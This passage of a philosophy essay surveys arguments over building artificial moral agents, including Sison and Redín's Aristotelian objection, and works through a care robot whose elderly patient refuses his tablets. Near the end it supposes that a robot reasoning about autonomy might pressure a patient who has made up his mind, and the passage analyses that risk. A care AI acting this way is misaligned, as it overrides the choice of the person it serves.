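Formosa and Ryan also consider direct objections to building moral machines, including the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's objection that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. They reply that people routinely make moral decisions without such agreement, and that every plausible theory forbids killing for fun. Their reply is fair, but a company that sells a million copies of a robot spreads its answer to a disputed question much further than a single nurse could.

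Another objection is that we want robots to serve us, and it would be wrong to keep a moral agent as a slave. The answer depends on the kind of agent. Formosa and Ryan think that a car with a simple rule for crashes has no moral status, so nobody wrongs it by making it work. A conscious robot with free will would have rights, but in their view this is a reason to treat it well rather than a reason not to make it, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is no reason not to have them. The comparison is weakened by the fact that most parents don't have children in order to own workers, whereas a company would build a robot for more or less that purpose.

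### The Aristotelian objection

In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) complain that neither side of the debate explains what a moral agent is. Drawing on Aristotle, they define a moral agent as one that performs voluntary actions, meaning actions that originate in the agent's own will and that the agent understands. People set a machine's goal, so the machine can choose only the means to it. Sison and Redín think this rules out moral agency however well the machine adapts, and that only a living human being can have the will and understanding that voluntary action requires.

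Sison and Redín also use Aristotle's distinction between making (*poiesis*) and doing (*praxis*). We can tell whether a carpenter's chair is good without knowing why she made it, but to judge a politician who gives money to the poor, we need to know whether he did it to help them or for publicity. Acting generously also helps to make someone a generous person. Sison and Redín class everything a robot does as making, so in their view we can judge a robot as a useful or useless instrument but not as good or evil.

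On this view, van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right to reject moral machines but miss the deeper reason, while Formosa and Ryan defend something that can't exist. Sison and Redín also argue that nothing about these machines is inevitable. The existence of landmines doesn't oblige any government to use them, and a law could require that a person always stay in control of a car or a weapon. They ask what we would gain by giving moral decisions to machines that can't take responsibility for them.

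They are right that people choose whether to put a machine in such a position, but people sometimes do, and somebody then has to decide how the machine should behave. In 2021 Sison and Redín cited a prediction that driverless cars would need another 30 years to transform transport. Waymo's cars now carry passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

The argument about goals is less secure. Aristotle thought that we all aim at flourishing and deliberate only about how to achieve it, and Sison and Redín accept flourishing as a starting point that nobody can prove. So the difference between people and machines can't simply be that people choose their final goal. Sison and Redín could say that our final goal belongs to our nature, whereas a robot's comes from someone else. Their argument would then depend on where an agent's goals came from, as Hakli and Mäkelä's did,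 and would be open to the same doubts.

Even if Sison and Redín are right about moral agency, their account doesn't settle whether to build explicit ethical agents. If we should judge a robot as an instrument, we should ask how well it does its job, and a care robot that can take account of a patient's wishes may do its job better. Sison and Redín seem to leave room for this, since they welcome Formosa and Ryan's proposal to judge each use of a robot in context.

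### A patient who says no

Suppose an 82-year-old man lives at home with a care robot. One evening he refuses his blood pressure tablet because it makes him dizzy and his daughter is coming to dinner. Missing one dose probably won't do him much harm, but missing a week of them might.

Someone working in roboethics would have asked, before that evening, whether the patient had agreed to have the robot or it had replaced a nurse he liked, who could see the record of his refusals, and whether he could tell anyone about the dizziness. Asaro would ask these questions too, but he would also examine the rule the robot follows when its patient refuses and ask who was legally liable if the rule failed.

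Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would want a safe robot that leaves the judgement to a human. It would offer the tablet, accept the man's refusal and tell a nurse, who would decide what to do. The nurse might ring him, hear about the dizziness and arrange for a different drug. Sison and Redín would support the same arrangement because they think only a person can have the practical wisdom to judge this man's reasons in these circumstances.

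Formosa and Ryan worry that a robot designed only for safety would keep trying to make a patient take his tablet. They would prefer one like EthEl, another of the Andersons' programs, which can weigh the possible harm against the patient's right to decide for himself. It should leave him alone if he misses only one dose.

A safe robot need not pester the patient, though. Its designers could program it to accept every refusal and to inform the nurse after the second in a row. That rule respects the patient's choice without any moral reasoning by the robot, but the designers have still made a moral decision, since he may not want the nurse to know. The Andersons designed EthEl to work out when a refusal is serious enough to report to a doctor or relative, so it also leaves the hardest cases to human judgement.

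The two designs differ more when the robot cannot reach anyone. Suppose he has refused his tablets for six days, he now seems confused, and a storm has cut off the telephone. The robot with the fixed rule would accept his refusal again and keep trying to call. A robot that could reason about his autonomy might conclude that the refusal was no longer fully his own and try harder to persuade him. This would help him if he was confused. If he was hard of hearing and had misunderstood the question, the robot would be pressuring a man who had made up his mind. To choose between the designs, we would need to know how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does. Either way, the people who arranged his care should have given him a second way to reach a nurse.
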